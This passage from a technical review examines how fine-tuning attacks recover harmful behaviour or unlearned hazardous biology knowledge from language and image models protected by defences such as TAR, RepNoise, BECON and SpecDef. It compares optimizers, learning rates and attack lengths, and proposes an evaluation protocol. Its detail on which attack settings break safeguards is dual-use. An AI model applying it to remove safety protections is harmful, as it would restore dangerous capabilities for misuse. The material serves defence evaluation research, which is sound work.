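A negative number means the immunized model learned the harmful task better than the unprotected one. Adam weakened the protection much more than altered images did on VMMRdb-196, but the reverse was true on Stanford Cars. Using synthetic images for immunization reduced protection more than Adam did on all three tasks where Li, Wang and colleagues tried it. A defence that held against Adam could still fail if the defender guessed the attacker's data wrongly.

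The other three methods were IMMA and MIMA, which protect image generators against imitation of particular artists, and CLAMP, which aims to resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Li, Wang and colleagues kept the same optimizer for these but raised the learning rate. At ten times the usual rate, MIMA's average protection fell from 20.8% to −5.3%. CLAMP's protection on Flowers-102 fell from 20.6% to 6.9%.

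They also rescaled the attention layers of the image generator before fine-tuning it. This left the model's outputs unchanged but made training act more strongly through some weights than others. With the strongest rescaling, IMMA's protection of Thomas Kinkade's style fell from 18.4% to 4.8%, and CLAMP's from 30.5% to 7.0%. The rescaling in effect gives different parts of the model different learning rates, as Adam does automatically. This is indirect evidence that IMMA and CLAMP depend on how the attacker distributes the training steps among the parameters.

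Protection remained weak even when the defender knew the attacker's settings in advance. When Li, Wang and colleagues immunized models using the same tripled learning rate as the attacker, nine of the ten combinations of method and artist still had less than half of their usual protection.

### Can small gradients slow an optimizer that rescales them?

Nguyen and colleagues, who had objected that a large condition number does not guarantee slow training, propose to make the harmful task's gradients small as well. Their argument rests on a pair of bounds for gradient descent on a strongly convex loss. In the notation used for Tran and Woo's theorem, the upper bound is

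Lₜ₊₁ − L* ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁺¹ (L₀ − L*) + [(ηλ₁ − 1)² / (2λ₁)] × S

where S is a weighted sum of the squared gradient sizes so far:

S = sum from i = 0 to t of (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁻ⁱ ‖gᵢ‖²

(The published sum starts at i = 1, which seems to be a slip, since it leaves out the first gradient.) With a learning rate of 1/λ₁, the second term disappears and only the familiar bound remains. The lower bound for learning rates below 1/(κλ₁) is

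Lₜ₊₁ − L* ≥ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁺¹ (L₀ − L*) − (η/2)(1 − ηλ_d/2) × S

A similar formula, which shrinks three times as fast, covers higher rates. The loss must therefore stay high if the condition number is large and the gradients remain small throughout the attack. Tran and Woo's theorem gives no such lower bound on the loss.

A simpler argument shows where the minimum comes from. On a convex loss, one step cannot lower the loss by more than the current slope multiplied by the distance moved. Gradient descent's distance is itself proportional to the slope, so the slope counts twice. For sign descent, where every parameter moves by η, it counts only once:

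- Gradient descent: largest possible drop per step = η × (sum of the squared gradient entries)
- Sign descent: largest possible drop per step = η × (sum of the absolute gradient entries)

If a defence makes every gradient 100 times smaller, the largest possible drop in loss shrinks by a factor of 10,000 for gradient descent but only by a factor of 100 for sign descent. Small gradients can therefore slow Adam too, but much less than they slow gradient descent.

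Adam still slows down because a gentler slope puts the minimum farther away when the gap in loss stays the same. If a convex loss is 2 above its minimum and its gradient has size 0.01, the minimum must be at least 200 units away. Adam's steps are no shorter than before, but it has farther to go. Dividing the whole loss by 100, as in the earlier valley example, does not move the minimum farther away, because it shrinks the gap in loss as much as the slope.

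These limits also assume a fixed learning rate, which the attacker can raise. High curvature limits how far they can raise it, which is the best reason for combining the two approaches. Within the theorem, however, the approaches are not really separate. A gradient of 0.01 with a loss gap of 2 is possible only if the smallest curvature is at most 0.000025, so a plateau on a strongly convex loss is already a form of poor conditioning.

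A neural network's loss is not convex, and a plateau around the released weights could end in a steep drop. Suppose one parameter must cross a plateau 1 unit wide with a slope of 0.0001, and the learning rate is 0.001. Gradient descent needs 10 million steps and sign descent needs 1,000. If the noise in the gradients is ten times their average, Adam takes shorter steps and needs roughly 10,000. The number of steps Adam needs depends more on the plateau's width and the gradient noise than on the slope, unless the gradients are close to ε.

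### Testing the plateau with AdamW

BECON, the method Nguyen and colleagues built on this theory, comes closer to modelling Adam than the theorem does. During immunization, it takes one step of fixed length ρ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest, and penalizes the resulting drop. Because the length is fixed, the penalty measures what an attacker could gain within that distance, however small the gradient is. But it doesn't control the slope beyond that distance, where AdamW could end up after enough steps.

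To raise the condition number, BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into groups and computes a gradient for each. It then makes the largest gradient larger and the smallest smaller. The squared ratio of their sizes is a lower bound on the condition number of an estimated curvature matrix. This takes little enough compute to use on a language model, but the matrix has no more nonzero curvatures than there are groups, so it describes very few of the directions in which a 7-billion-parameter model can move.

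Most of the protection seems to come from the plateau. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest maths problems. Without immunization, a moderation model flagged 23.9% of the fine-tuned model's replies to malicious prompts. It flagged 20.1% with the condition-number part alone, 10.4% with the plateau part alone and 3.7% with both.

They then fine-tuned the model on harmful examples alone, using AdamW. They varied the number of epochs in one set of runs and the learning rate in another. Both sets evidently start from 5 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, so their results can be compared by expressing each setting as a multiple of its starting value.

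| Epochs or learning rate, relative to the starting point | Harmful score with more epochs | Harmful score with a higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3.4% | – |
| 4 | 27.5% | – |
| 5 | – | 34.3% |
| 10 | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| 20 | 52.5% | – |
| 100 | – | 54.5% |

Raising the learning rate tenfold had nearly the same effect as training ten times as long, as one would expect if the weights had to move a certain distance before the harmful behaviour returned. The attacker can cover that distance with longer steps, without extra computing time. Gradient descent with small steps would show a similar trade-off, so the pattern is not specific to Adam. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

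RepNoise, an earlier defence that adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful text, outperformed BECON at five times the starting learning rate, with a harmful score of 9.6% compared with 34.3%. At ten times the starting rate, RepNoise's score rose to 54.5%, so a comparison at a single learning rate could favour either method.

The relearning test was milder. Nguyen and colleagues used the unlearning method NPO, with and without BECON, to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. They scored the model on multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxies benchmark (WMDP), where guessing gives about 25%. After three epochs of relearning, accuracy rose from 26% to 51% with NPO alone but stayed at 26% with BECON. With 60 relearning examples, it reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON.

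This is a large improvement against a short attack. But in the harmful fine-tuning runs, BECON also looked almost perfect at 5 epochs and had lost most of its effect by 50. A relearning attack that ran several times as long, or used a higher learning rate, might well recover much more. We can't use the theory to predict whether it would, because the bounds cover only gradient descent on the full dataset.

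### Raising the curvature until training diverges

One defence against an attacker who crosses plateaus by taking longer steps is to make long steps impossible. SpecDef, the method of Rosati and colleagues, does this by multiplying some of the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor that can reach a million or more. A compensating layer next to each changed matrix cancels the effect on the model's outputs. The changed weights still affect training, because the network's largest curvature has a lower bound that includes a weight matrix's largest singular value as a factor.

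A two-parameter model shows why this also affects Adam. Suppose its output is c × w, with both parameters equal to 1. If the defender changes w to 1,000 and c to 0.001, the output stays the same, but the curvature along c rises from 1 to a million. Gradient descent now diverges if its learning rate is much above 0.000002.

With Adam, by contrast, a learning rate of 0.00001 means that a step in c changes the output by 0.00001 without the defence and by 0.01 when the defender's multiplier is a thousand. An attacker who wants to move the output by 1 gets there a thousand times faster. But if the multiplier is a million, the same step changes the output by 10 and overshoots badly. Adam cannot correct this by rescaling, because the size of the gradient does not set its step length.

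In this example, gradient descent's highest usable learning rate falls with the square of the multiplier, while Adam's falls only in proportion to it. A defence tuned to stop gradient descent might therefore use a multiplier that helps Adam.

Rosati and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples with AdamW. They trained the model until it reached a harmful score of 60% or diverged, which they defined as a doubling of its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text). At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, this took 293 steps without SpecDef and 33 steps with SpecDef at a multiplier of 1,000. For a 20-billion-parameter model, SpecDef reduced the number of steps from 580 to 16. At least one SpecDef run diverged for each model, so part of the speed-up didn't help the attacker, but the average final scores were still above 60%.

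Higher multipliers had the intended effect. The next table shows final accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after attacks on a Llama-3.1-8B model from which another method had removed hazardous biology knowledge. Besides AdamW, Rosati and colleagues tried Muon and two optimizers that estimate the loss's curvature along each parameter, Sophia and AdaHessian. A multiplier of 1 means no SpecDef.

| Optimizer and learning rate | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 1,000 | Multiplier 10,000 |
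|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 10⁻⁶ | 62% | 42%, some runs diverged | 20%, all diverged |
| AdamW, 10⁻⁵ | 66% | 24%, all diverged | 22%, all diverged |
| AdaHessian, 10⁻⁶ | 62% | 47%, some diverged | 19%, all diverged |
| Sophia, 10⁻⁵ | 63% | 21%, all diverged | – |
| Muon, 10⁻⁵ | 29% | 53% | 50%, some diverged |
| Muon, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 61% | 62% | 41%, all diverged |

Muon performed best. A multiplier of 1,000 helped it at both learning rates, and its runs did not all diverge until the multiplier was higher (100,000 at the lower learning rate). Sophia performed worst, although it is supposed to adapt to curvature.

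The multiplier needed also depended on the task. When the attacker was relearning biology, a multiplier of 10,000 made every AdamW run diverge. In the harmful fine-tuning test at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the average score was still 62% with that multiplier, and all runs diverged only when Rosati and colleagues raised it to a million. A developer would have to choose a multiplier high enough for whichever combination of task and optimizer needs the largest one.

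An attacker could respond by lowering the learning rate. Rosati and colleagues argue that this has limited use because many language models stop learning with SGD or Adam below a rate of about 10⁻⁶. They therefore suggest starting with a multiplier of at least a million, the reciprocal of that rate. But the AdamW tests on Llama went no lower than 10⁻⁶, and the minimum rate at which a model still learns could differ after SpecDef has changed the scale of its weights.

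SpecDef barely affects a model that nobody trains further. Even with a multiplier of a billion, scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one point or less. But it disrupts harmless training as well as harmful training, so fine-tuning the model on legal documents would also diverge. SpecDef also works partly because the attack breaks the model. In one test, an image generator unlearned with ESD produced 59 instances of nudity before fine-tuning and 311 after an attack without SpecDef. With SpecDef, it produced none after the attack, fewer than before it, probably because it no longer produced recognizable images.

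Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows enough about such a defence can restore fast training using resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. They therefore see slower training as useful for preventing accidental misuse, but as little security against a determined attacker.

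## Is Adam the attacker's best choice, and how much depends on the learning rate?

AdamW is usually a strong choice for attacking language models, most of which were also pretrained with it. But a poor learning rate can cancel its advantage. A defence called TAR seemed to hold for an entire AdamW attack at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but AdamW broke it in about 126 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶. On models pretrained with AdamW, no other optimizer tested clearly beat well-tuned AdamW. Models pretrained with Muon seem to be an exception, since they relearn faster under Muon.

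### One optimizer, five learning rates

The most informative test of the learning rate comes from Rosati and colleagues, who used AdamW to try to restore hazardous biology knowledge in several protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They tried five learning rates, with three random seeds each. An attack ended when the model answered more than 60% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, when training diverged, or, apparently, after 510 steps.

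The table gives the average number of steps at four of the five learning rates. A percentage in brackets is the average final accuracy of attacks that ran for all 510 steps. Besides RMU, NPO and RepNoise, the table includes two more unlearning methods, ELM and GradDiff. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. TAR (tampering attack resistance) trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

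| Model | Accuracy before attack | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 510 (56%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 510 (47%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28% | 510 (51%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| GradDiff | 23% | 510 (44%) | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | 510 (31%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, TAR appears to resist relearning almost completely, since accuracy rose by only about two percentage points. At 10⁻⁵, every model in the table passed 60% accuracy within about 70 steps.

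TAR did delay the attack, which took 66 steps even at the attacker's best learning rate, compared with 10 for the undefended model. TAR's low starting accuracy probably explains little of this delay. The undefended model did have less to relearn, because it already answered 48% of the questions correctly, but ELM started at only 20% and the attack on it took 20 steps.

The learning rate also changed the ranking of the defences. At 10⁻⁶, RepNoise ended with lower accuracy than NPO, so it looked more resistant, but at 5 × 10⁻⁶ the attack overcame RepNoise in 40 steps and NPO in 66. Both comparisons used AdamW, so if a ranking changes between SGD at one learning rate and Adam at another, the optimizer isn't necessarily the cause.

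Testing with only one random seed could also be misleading. GradDiff's average of 223 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶ has a standard deviation of 248, which fits one run that used all 510 steps and two that took about 80 each. A developer who saw only the 510-step run would have thought GradDiff far stronger than TAR.

Fan and colleagues designed a version of NPO to resist relearning, but in this test it was only slightly more resistant than ordinary NPO. Relearning took 73 steps instead of 66 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and 43 instead of 40 at 10⁻⁵.

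Rosati and colleagues found a similar pattern with Deep Ignorance, a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the model reached only 48% accuracy in 510 steps, but at 3 × 10⁻⁵ it passed 60% in about 126. The attack also succeeded at 10⁻⁵, in around 200 steps, when larger effective batches made the gradients less noisy.

### Why the lowest rate failed

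The attack at 10⁻⁶ may have failed because it ended too soon. Adam moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so 510 steps at a constant rate of 10⁻⁶ can move it by about 0.00051. TAR's successful attacks could move it by up to 0.00063 at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.00066 at 10⁻⁵. The attack at 10⁻⁶ might have succeeded with a few hundred more steps.

This explanation doesn't work for RMU. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 40 steps were enough, allowing at most 0.0002 of movement. At 10⁻⁶, the attacker was allowed two and a half times as much movement and still reached only 56%. RepNoise shows the same pattern, but the undefended model needed less total movement at 10⁻⁶ than at higher rates. Something about the defended models made small steps especially ineffective.

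Rosati and colleagues think these defences leave the model on a locally flat part of the harmful loss. When RepNoise, NPO and GradDiff resisted the attack, the gradients became small and the loss stopped changing. Noisy gradients seem a less likely cause, because using larger batches and averaging gradients over ten batches did little to weaken most of the defences.

They then applied SpecDef with a multiplier of only 10. RMU, RepNoise and NPO had all resisted the attack for 510 steps without this change, apparently at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but with it the attacks succeeded in 23, 26 and 73 steps respectively. Attacks on TAR ended after 70 steps on average, but at least one diverged and the average accuracy was only 51%. Rosati and colleagues take this as evidence that sharper curvature undoes the flatness. A simpler explanation may be that a small multiplier acts like a higher learning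 rate for Adam, as in the two-parameter example. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the attack on RMU succeeded in 30 steps without SpecDef.

The lowest useful learning rate also depends on the model. For the unfiltered version of Deep Ignorance, Rosati and colleagues put it at 10⁻⁵, ten times their usual figure. A developer who reuses a learning rate from another model could therefore run an attack that barely trains the model.

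### Optimizers that estimate curvature

If a defence works by flattening the loss, an optimizer that measures curvature might defeat it faster than Adam. Rosati and colleagues attacked the same defences with two such optimizers, Sophia and AdaHessian, and with Muon. They conclude that Sophia and AdaHessian are often more effective than Adam.

At the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁶, AdaHessian was much better than AdamW. It broke RepNoise in 65 steps and RMU in 183, while AdamW broke neither within 510. This wasn't just faster training in general, since AdaHessian took 146 steps on the undefended model and AdamW took 93.

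The advantage disappears when each optimizer uses its best learning rate. The next table gives the fewest steps each optimizer needed to bring average accuracy to about 60% without any run diverging. If no learning rate achieved this, the table gives the final accuracy at the highest rate tested.

| Model | AdamW | Sophia | AdaHessian | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 10 | 16 | 56 | 190 |
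| RMU | 23 | 46 | 70 | 58% |
| RepNoise | 30 | 30 | 45 | 410 |
| NPO | 40 | 60 | 120 | 55% |
| GradDiff | 50 | 73 | 313 | 44% |
| TAR | 66 | 86 | 25%, all diverged | 29%, some diverged |

AdamW was the fastest, or tied for fastest, against every model, but the comparison favours it because it was tested at five learning rates and the others at three. AdaHessian usually got faster as its learning rate rose to 5 × 10⁻⁶, the highest tested for it, and might have caught up at a higher one. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, Sophia was faster than AdamW against TAR (86 steps compared with 126) and about equal on most of the others. An AdaHessian step also takes more computation than an AdamW step, so step counts understate how much computation AdaHessian needs relative to AdamW.

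The TAR results show the danger of testing with only one unusual optimizer. Every AdaHessian run against TAR diverged, with accuracy still between 25% and 28%. An evaluator who used only AdaHessian could have called TAR the strongest defence in the table, even though Sophia and AdamW both broke it in under 100 steps.

Muon's results are harder to interpret. Rosati and colleagues suggest that Muon did badly because the defences don't rely on poor conditioning, which Muon is good at overcoming. But Muon was also slow on the undefended model. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the model's accuracy rose only from about 48% to 52% in 765 steps. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, Muon needed 190 steps, so the learning rates may have been too low.

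### Searching over optimizers

Researchers have varied the attacker's optimizer since at least 2024. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a safeguard called TAR and tested it against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks with different optimizers, learning rates, schedules and batch sizes. They assumed an attacker with a limited budget, such as 500 steps, and found TAR far more resistant than the 12 other safeguards they tested.

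Their test suite was unusually broad for its time, but it had two weaknesses as a measure of the worst case. They added some attacks because those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. This is good practice during development, but it also gave them a chance to fix TAR against the same attacks they later used to score it. They also averaged the results over all attacks, although an attacker needs only one that works. If 25 attacks left accuracy at 25% and one raised it to 60%, the average would be about 26%, and the defence would look nearly perfect.

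A search for the strongest attack avoids the averaging problem. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, searched automatically for settings that would make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. They ran three searches of 70 trials each and scored harmfulness from 0 to 1:

| Search | Best harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| AdamW, 64 harmful examples | About 0.63 |
| AdamW, SGD or AdaFactor, 64 harmful examples | Similar, and AdamW was still best |
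| AdamW, larger set of 3,000 harmful examples | About 0.70 |

AdaFactor is an adaptive optimizer that uses less memory than Adam. Adding AdaFactor and SGD to the search did not produce a stronger attack, but adding more data did. Hossain and colleagues therefore treat AdamW as a reasonable default and use it for all fine-tuning in their main benchmark.

This is good evidence about what an attacker with a limited number of trials can expect, but weaker evidence about the best that SGD could do. The second search divided the same 70 trials among three optimizers, and the learning rates in the main benchmark stop at 10⁻³, which could be far too low for SGD. The model also had only ordinary safety training, so this experiment couldn't have detected whether a defence built to resist AdamW might leave some other optimizer with an advantage.

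### Models pretrained with another optimizer

The best optimizer for an attack may depend on which one the developer used for pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained language models of up to a billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed for each model to match one trained on unfiltered data. They attacked each model with its own pretraining optimizer because AdamW was slower than Muon against models pretrained with Muon, though they do not say by how much.

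They cite two earlier studies as evidence that fine-tuning works less well with a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining: *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Can Muon Fine-Tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu and colleagues, 2026). Such a mismatch could also help explain Muon's poor results on Llama, with or without a defense, if Llama's developers pretrained it with AdamW.

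AdamW's success in most published attacks may therefore be partly due to its popularity in pretraining. As more developers pretrain with Muon, tests that use only AdamW could overstate resistance.

The optimizer affected the length of an attack more than it affected how some methods compared. For 113-million-parameter models pretrained on filtered data, the attacker needed 0.27 million tokens of medical text when both pretraining and attack used AdamW, and 0.13 million when both used Muon. Unlearning with RMU raised these figures to 0.32 and 0.17 million, about 1.2 and 1.3 times as much text. However, some of these attacks were only about three steps long, so a small change such as a gradual warm-up of the learning rate could matter a great deal. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, a three-step warm-up was best for AdamW and no warm-up was best for Muon.

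Their search also shows why the learning rate needs tuning for each model as well as each optimizer. The fastest AdamW attack used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ against models pretrained with AdamW on filtered data, but 10⁻³ against similar models whose medical knowledge had also been suppressed during pretraining. An evaluator who tuned the attack on the first kind of model and reused it on the second would have overestimated how well the suppression worked.

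### What happens when the attacker keeps training?

An attacker who has the weights can also train for longer. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but other researchers' tests support only several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues discuss.

The attack can also be too weak in other ways. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster, which penalizes progress after one simulated harmful training step, against an attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score was at least 0.82 after their full-strength attack.

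In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested training length more directly. Qi and colleagues had already overturned some of the original conclusions about TAR and RepNoise by changing details such as the random seed, learning-rate schedule, prompt format and data. Zloczower and colleagues kept those details fixed and trained for longer. They applied each of six defences separately to four language models, then fine-tuned the defended models with AdamW on 9,000 harmful examples at three peak learning rates. Each of the 72 runs lasted 3,375 steps, or three passes over the data.

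The final model was more harmful than the released one in all 72 runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. After three epochs at the highest learning rate, the six defended Llama-3.1 models were almost as harmful as the undefended one, scoring between 0.515 and 0.527 compared with 0.528.

The 72-out-of-72 result is weaker than it sounds because many of the defended models started close to zero, where almost any change would have been an increase, and an increase of 0.022 would matter little to an attacker. The comparison with the undefended model is more convincing. In most runs, harmfulness also rose during the first epoch, over much the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the attacker didn't need to train for unusually long.

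One combination did resist the attack at every learning rate: Zephyr with a defence called VAA, where harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069. But VAA had already lowered Zephyr's score on general questions from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, so the resistant model was also much less capable. In other runs, the attack itself reduced the model's general ability. On Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, so an attacker would have done better to stop early.

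Zloczower and colleagues used one seed for each run and didn't vary the optimizer. Their early checkpoints also underestimate the strength of a short attack, because the learning rate was still rising for the first 337 steps. An attacker who planned to stop at step 300 would have chosen a different schedule.

### Why an untuned SGD attack overstates resistance

To see how much longer Adam's steps can be than SGD's, consider a model with a billion parameters whose gradient has a total length of 1, a common limit in language-model training. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, an SGD step has a length of 0.0001. If Adam uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and moves every parameter by the full amount, its step has a length of

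10⁻⁵ × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.32

Adam's step is about 3,000 times as long as SGD's, although its learning rate is ten times lower. Noisy gradients would shorten Adam's step, perhaps to a tenth, but it would still be hundreds of times as long as SGD's. Without noise, SGD would need a learning rate of about 0.3 to move as far as Adam.

By this estimate, Chen and colleagues' SGD attacks on TOFU may hardly have moved the weights, since they used the same learning rate on a model of about this size. A developer could get the same apparent resistance from an unlearning method that doesn't resist relearning, by testing it with an attack that doesn't train the model.

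Tuning SGD's learning rate would remove this kind of false resistance. But even a carefully tuned SGD attack can't replace an Adam attack, because Adam may get past steep curvature that holds SGD back.

A quick way to check an attack is to run it on an undefended model. That model still contains the knowledge or ability in question, so a reasonable attack should quickly improve its performance. If an SGD attack leaves both the undefended and the unlearned model unchanged, the evaluator has learned nothing about the unlearning.

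### A test protocol

Together with the controls suggested for image generators, these results lead to a fuller test:

1. Set a budget in training tokens and computing time, and make it several times larger than a successful attack on the undefended model needs.
2. Attack the unlearned model, the undefended model and a retrained model with the same data.
3. Use AdamW, SGD with momentum, and the optimizer that the developer used for pretraining.
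4. Tune the learning rate separately for every combination of model and optimizer, with the same number of trials for each.
5. Reject attacks that destroy too much of the model's general ability.
6. Repeat the best attacks with new random seeds.
7. Report the strongest attack, followed by the best result for each optimizer.

The undefended model shows whether the attack works at all, and the retrained model controls for how fast each optimizer learns in general. Retraining a large language model may be too expensive, so the evaluator may have to use a smaller model or an artificial benchmark such as TOFU.

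Separate tuning should continue until the best learning rate falls inside the range tested rather than at its edge. Glarou and Jaggi checked this for every model and found that the next lower and next higher rates were slower or failed. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, Muon usually did best at the highest rate tested, so its best rate is unknown.

The limit on lost ability matters because an automatic search will otherwise find attacks that wreck the model. When Hossain and colleagues searched only for the highest harmfulness score, one attack lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 59% to 18%. Their main results exclude any attack that lowers a model's score by more than 10% of its original value. The exact limit is a judgement call, since someone who wants a single fact might tolerate more damage than someone who wants a capable assistant, so it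 would help to report results at two or three limits.

The best of many trials is partly lucky, so the evaluator should choose the settings first, then rerun them with new seeds and report those runs. The evaluator should also count runs that never reach the threshold separately, because averaging them in at the maximum number of steps gives figures like GradDiff's 223, which doesn't describe any of the three attacks.

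The full protocol is practical if the evaluator tunes with one seed. Three models, three optimizers and seven learning rates make 63 attacks. Repeating the best setting for each of the nine combinations of model and optimizer with three new seeds adds 27, for a total of 90. Running every setting with three seeds would take 189. Many of the attacks on language models described here succeeded within 100 steps, so most runs could stop early. The evaluator could use that time to run much longer attacks on the models that seem to resist relearning.

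## How could unlearning be designed to withstand adaptive optimizers?

The safest design leaves little for any optimizer to recover. Keeping hazardous text out of the pretraining data comes closest, but developers have to do it before training. For an existing model, developers can look for weights from which relearning is slow, or train the model against simulated attacks. Both approaches work against attacks like those the developers planned for, but they have lost much of their benefit when attackers changed the learning rate or optimizer.

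A developer could also adapt Tran and Woo's bound to an attacker who rescales gradients. This is straightforward if the rescaling is fixed, but Adam's rescaling changes throughout the attack.

### Flattening the forget loss

Fan and colleagues reason that relearning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an unlearned model should stay unlearned after any small change. They build the worst such change into the usual unlearning objective:

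minimize over θ: [largest forget loss(θ + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ] + weight × retain loss(θ)

Researchers originally developed sharpness-aware minimization to help models generalize to new data. In unlearning, it simulates a relearning attacker who tries to raise the forget loss by making a change δ to the weights, where ρ limits the total length of δ.

Finding the worst δ exactly would take too long, so the method uses a single step of length ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest:

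δ = ρ g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the forget loss. The method computes a new gradient at θ + δ and applies it to the original weights, together with the gradient of the retain loss. When ρ is small, this is nearly the same as minimizing

forget loss(θ) + ρ ‖g‖

so the method favours weights around which the forget loss is flat, much as BECON does.

To test it, Fan and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr using three unlearning methods, each with and without the addition. They then fine-tuned each model on a few examples from the forget set. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives about 25%, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before the attack.

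| Unlearning method | MMLU | WMDP before attack | 20 examples, 1 epoch | 60 examples, 1 epoch | 20 examples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| GradDiff | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| GradDiff, sharpness-aware | 46% | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU, sharpness-aware | 57% | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

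The addition helped NPO and GradDiff resist relearning from 20 examples a great deal, even over three epochs. It helped much less against 60 different examples, although the model saw the same number of examples in total. A developer who tested only repeated training on a small set would therefore overestimate the protection.

RMU gained very little resistance. It changes only three of the model's 32 layers, and the simulated attacker could change only the first seven, while a real attacker can train all 32. In a separate comparison, RMU became more resistant when the simulated attacker could change more layers.

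Fan and colleagues do not say which optimizer their attacker used, but the size of ρ suggests a problem with Adam. They set ρ to 0.01, measured across all parameters together. If AdamW moves each of Zephyr's 7 billion parameters by 10⁻⁵, the step is about 0.84 long, or 84 times ρ. Even if noisy gradients cut it to a tenth of that length, the attacker would leave the protected neighbourhood on the first step. The objective does not ensure that the forget loss is also flatter farther out, though it may be.

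This could help explain why the method added so little in Rosati and colleagues' AdamW attacks.

Raising ρ can also remove knowledge the model should keep. Fan and colleagues also tested the method on MUSE, a benchmark for removing the Harry Potter books or BBC news articles from a language model. After relearning, the score for reproducing the books word for word was 67.5 with ordinary NPO, 58.4 with ρ = 0.01 and 53.0 with ρ = 0.1. But the score for knowledge the model should have kept fell from 35.5 to 23.9 when they raised ρ from 0.01 to 0.1.

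The extra gradient also makes sharpness-aware unlearning slower. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as ordinary unlearning with Adam on MUSE.

### Unlearning with a coarser optimizer

Lang and colleagues kept the unlearning objective the same and changed the optimizer that the developer uses to unlearn. They rank optimizers by how much information each step uses. Sophia, which estimates curvature, ranks above Adam, and Adam ranks above signAdam, which keeps only the sign of Adam's update:

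θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η sign(mₜ)

Below these are zeroth-order optimizers, which never compute a gradient. They nudge the weights a small distance μ forwards and backwards along a random direction u, and estimate the slope from the difference in loss:

estimated gradient = average over u of { [L(θ + μu) − L(θ − μu)] / 2μ } × u

Zeroth-order unlearning follows a noisy estimate of the gradient of a smoothed loss, in which each point's value is the average loss over its neighbourhood. Like sharpness-aware unlearning, it therefore favours solutions that survive small changes to the weights, but it averages over random changes, while sharpness-aware unlearning optimizes against the worst one.

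The evidence that coarser optimizers make unlearning more durable depends on how coarse the optimizer is and what happens to the model afterwards. Using only signs clearly helped against quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and can accidentally reverse unlearning. Lang and colleagues used NPO to remove the Harry Potter books from a model, then quantized it to 4 bits. The model's score for reproducing the text word for word was 48.5 after unlearning with Adam and 30.7 after unlearning with signAdam. Against relearning, however, the sign-based optimizers improved on Adam only occasionally.

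Models unlearned with the zeroth-order optimizer resisted relearning much better. After 100 relearning steps on MUSE, they had recovered the least of all the models compared, whether they were unlearned with NPO or GradDiff. But they had also forgotten less before the attack. With NPO on the Harry Potter books, their initial score for word-for-word recall was 20.7, compared with zero for Adam. They also scored lower on knowledge they should have kept, at 36.6 compared with 53.7.

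Lang and colleagues therefore combined Adam with the zeroth-order optimizer. Their hybrid method alternates between them, for example taking 20 steps with Adam and then 20 with the zeroth-order optimizer, and always finishes with zeroth-order steps. On the Harry Potter books, before the attack, it removed the target knowledge as completely as Adam did and preserved slightly more of the other knowledge.

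They show the relearning results as graphs without exact values, but the pattern is fairly consistent across benchmarks:

- On MUSE, the hybrid recovered less than Adam, signAdam or sharpness-aware unlearning after 100 relearning steps.
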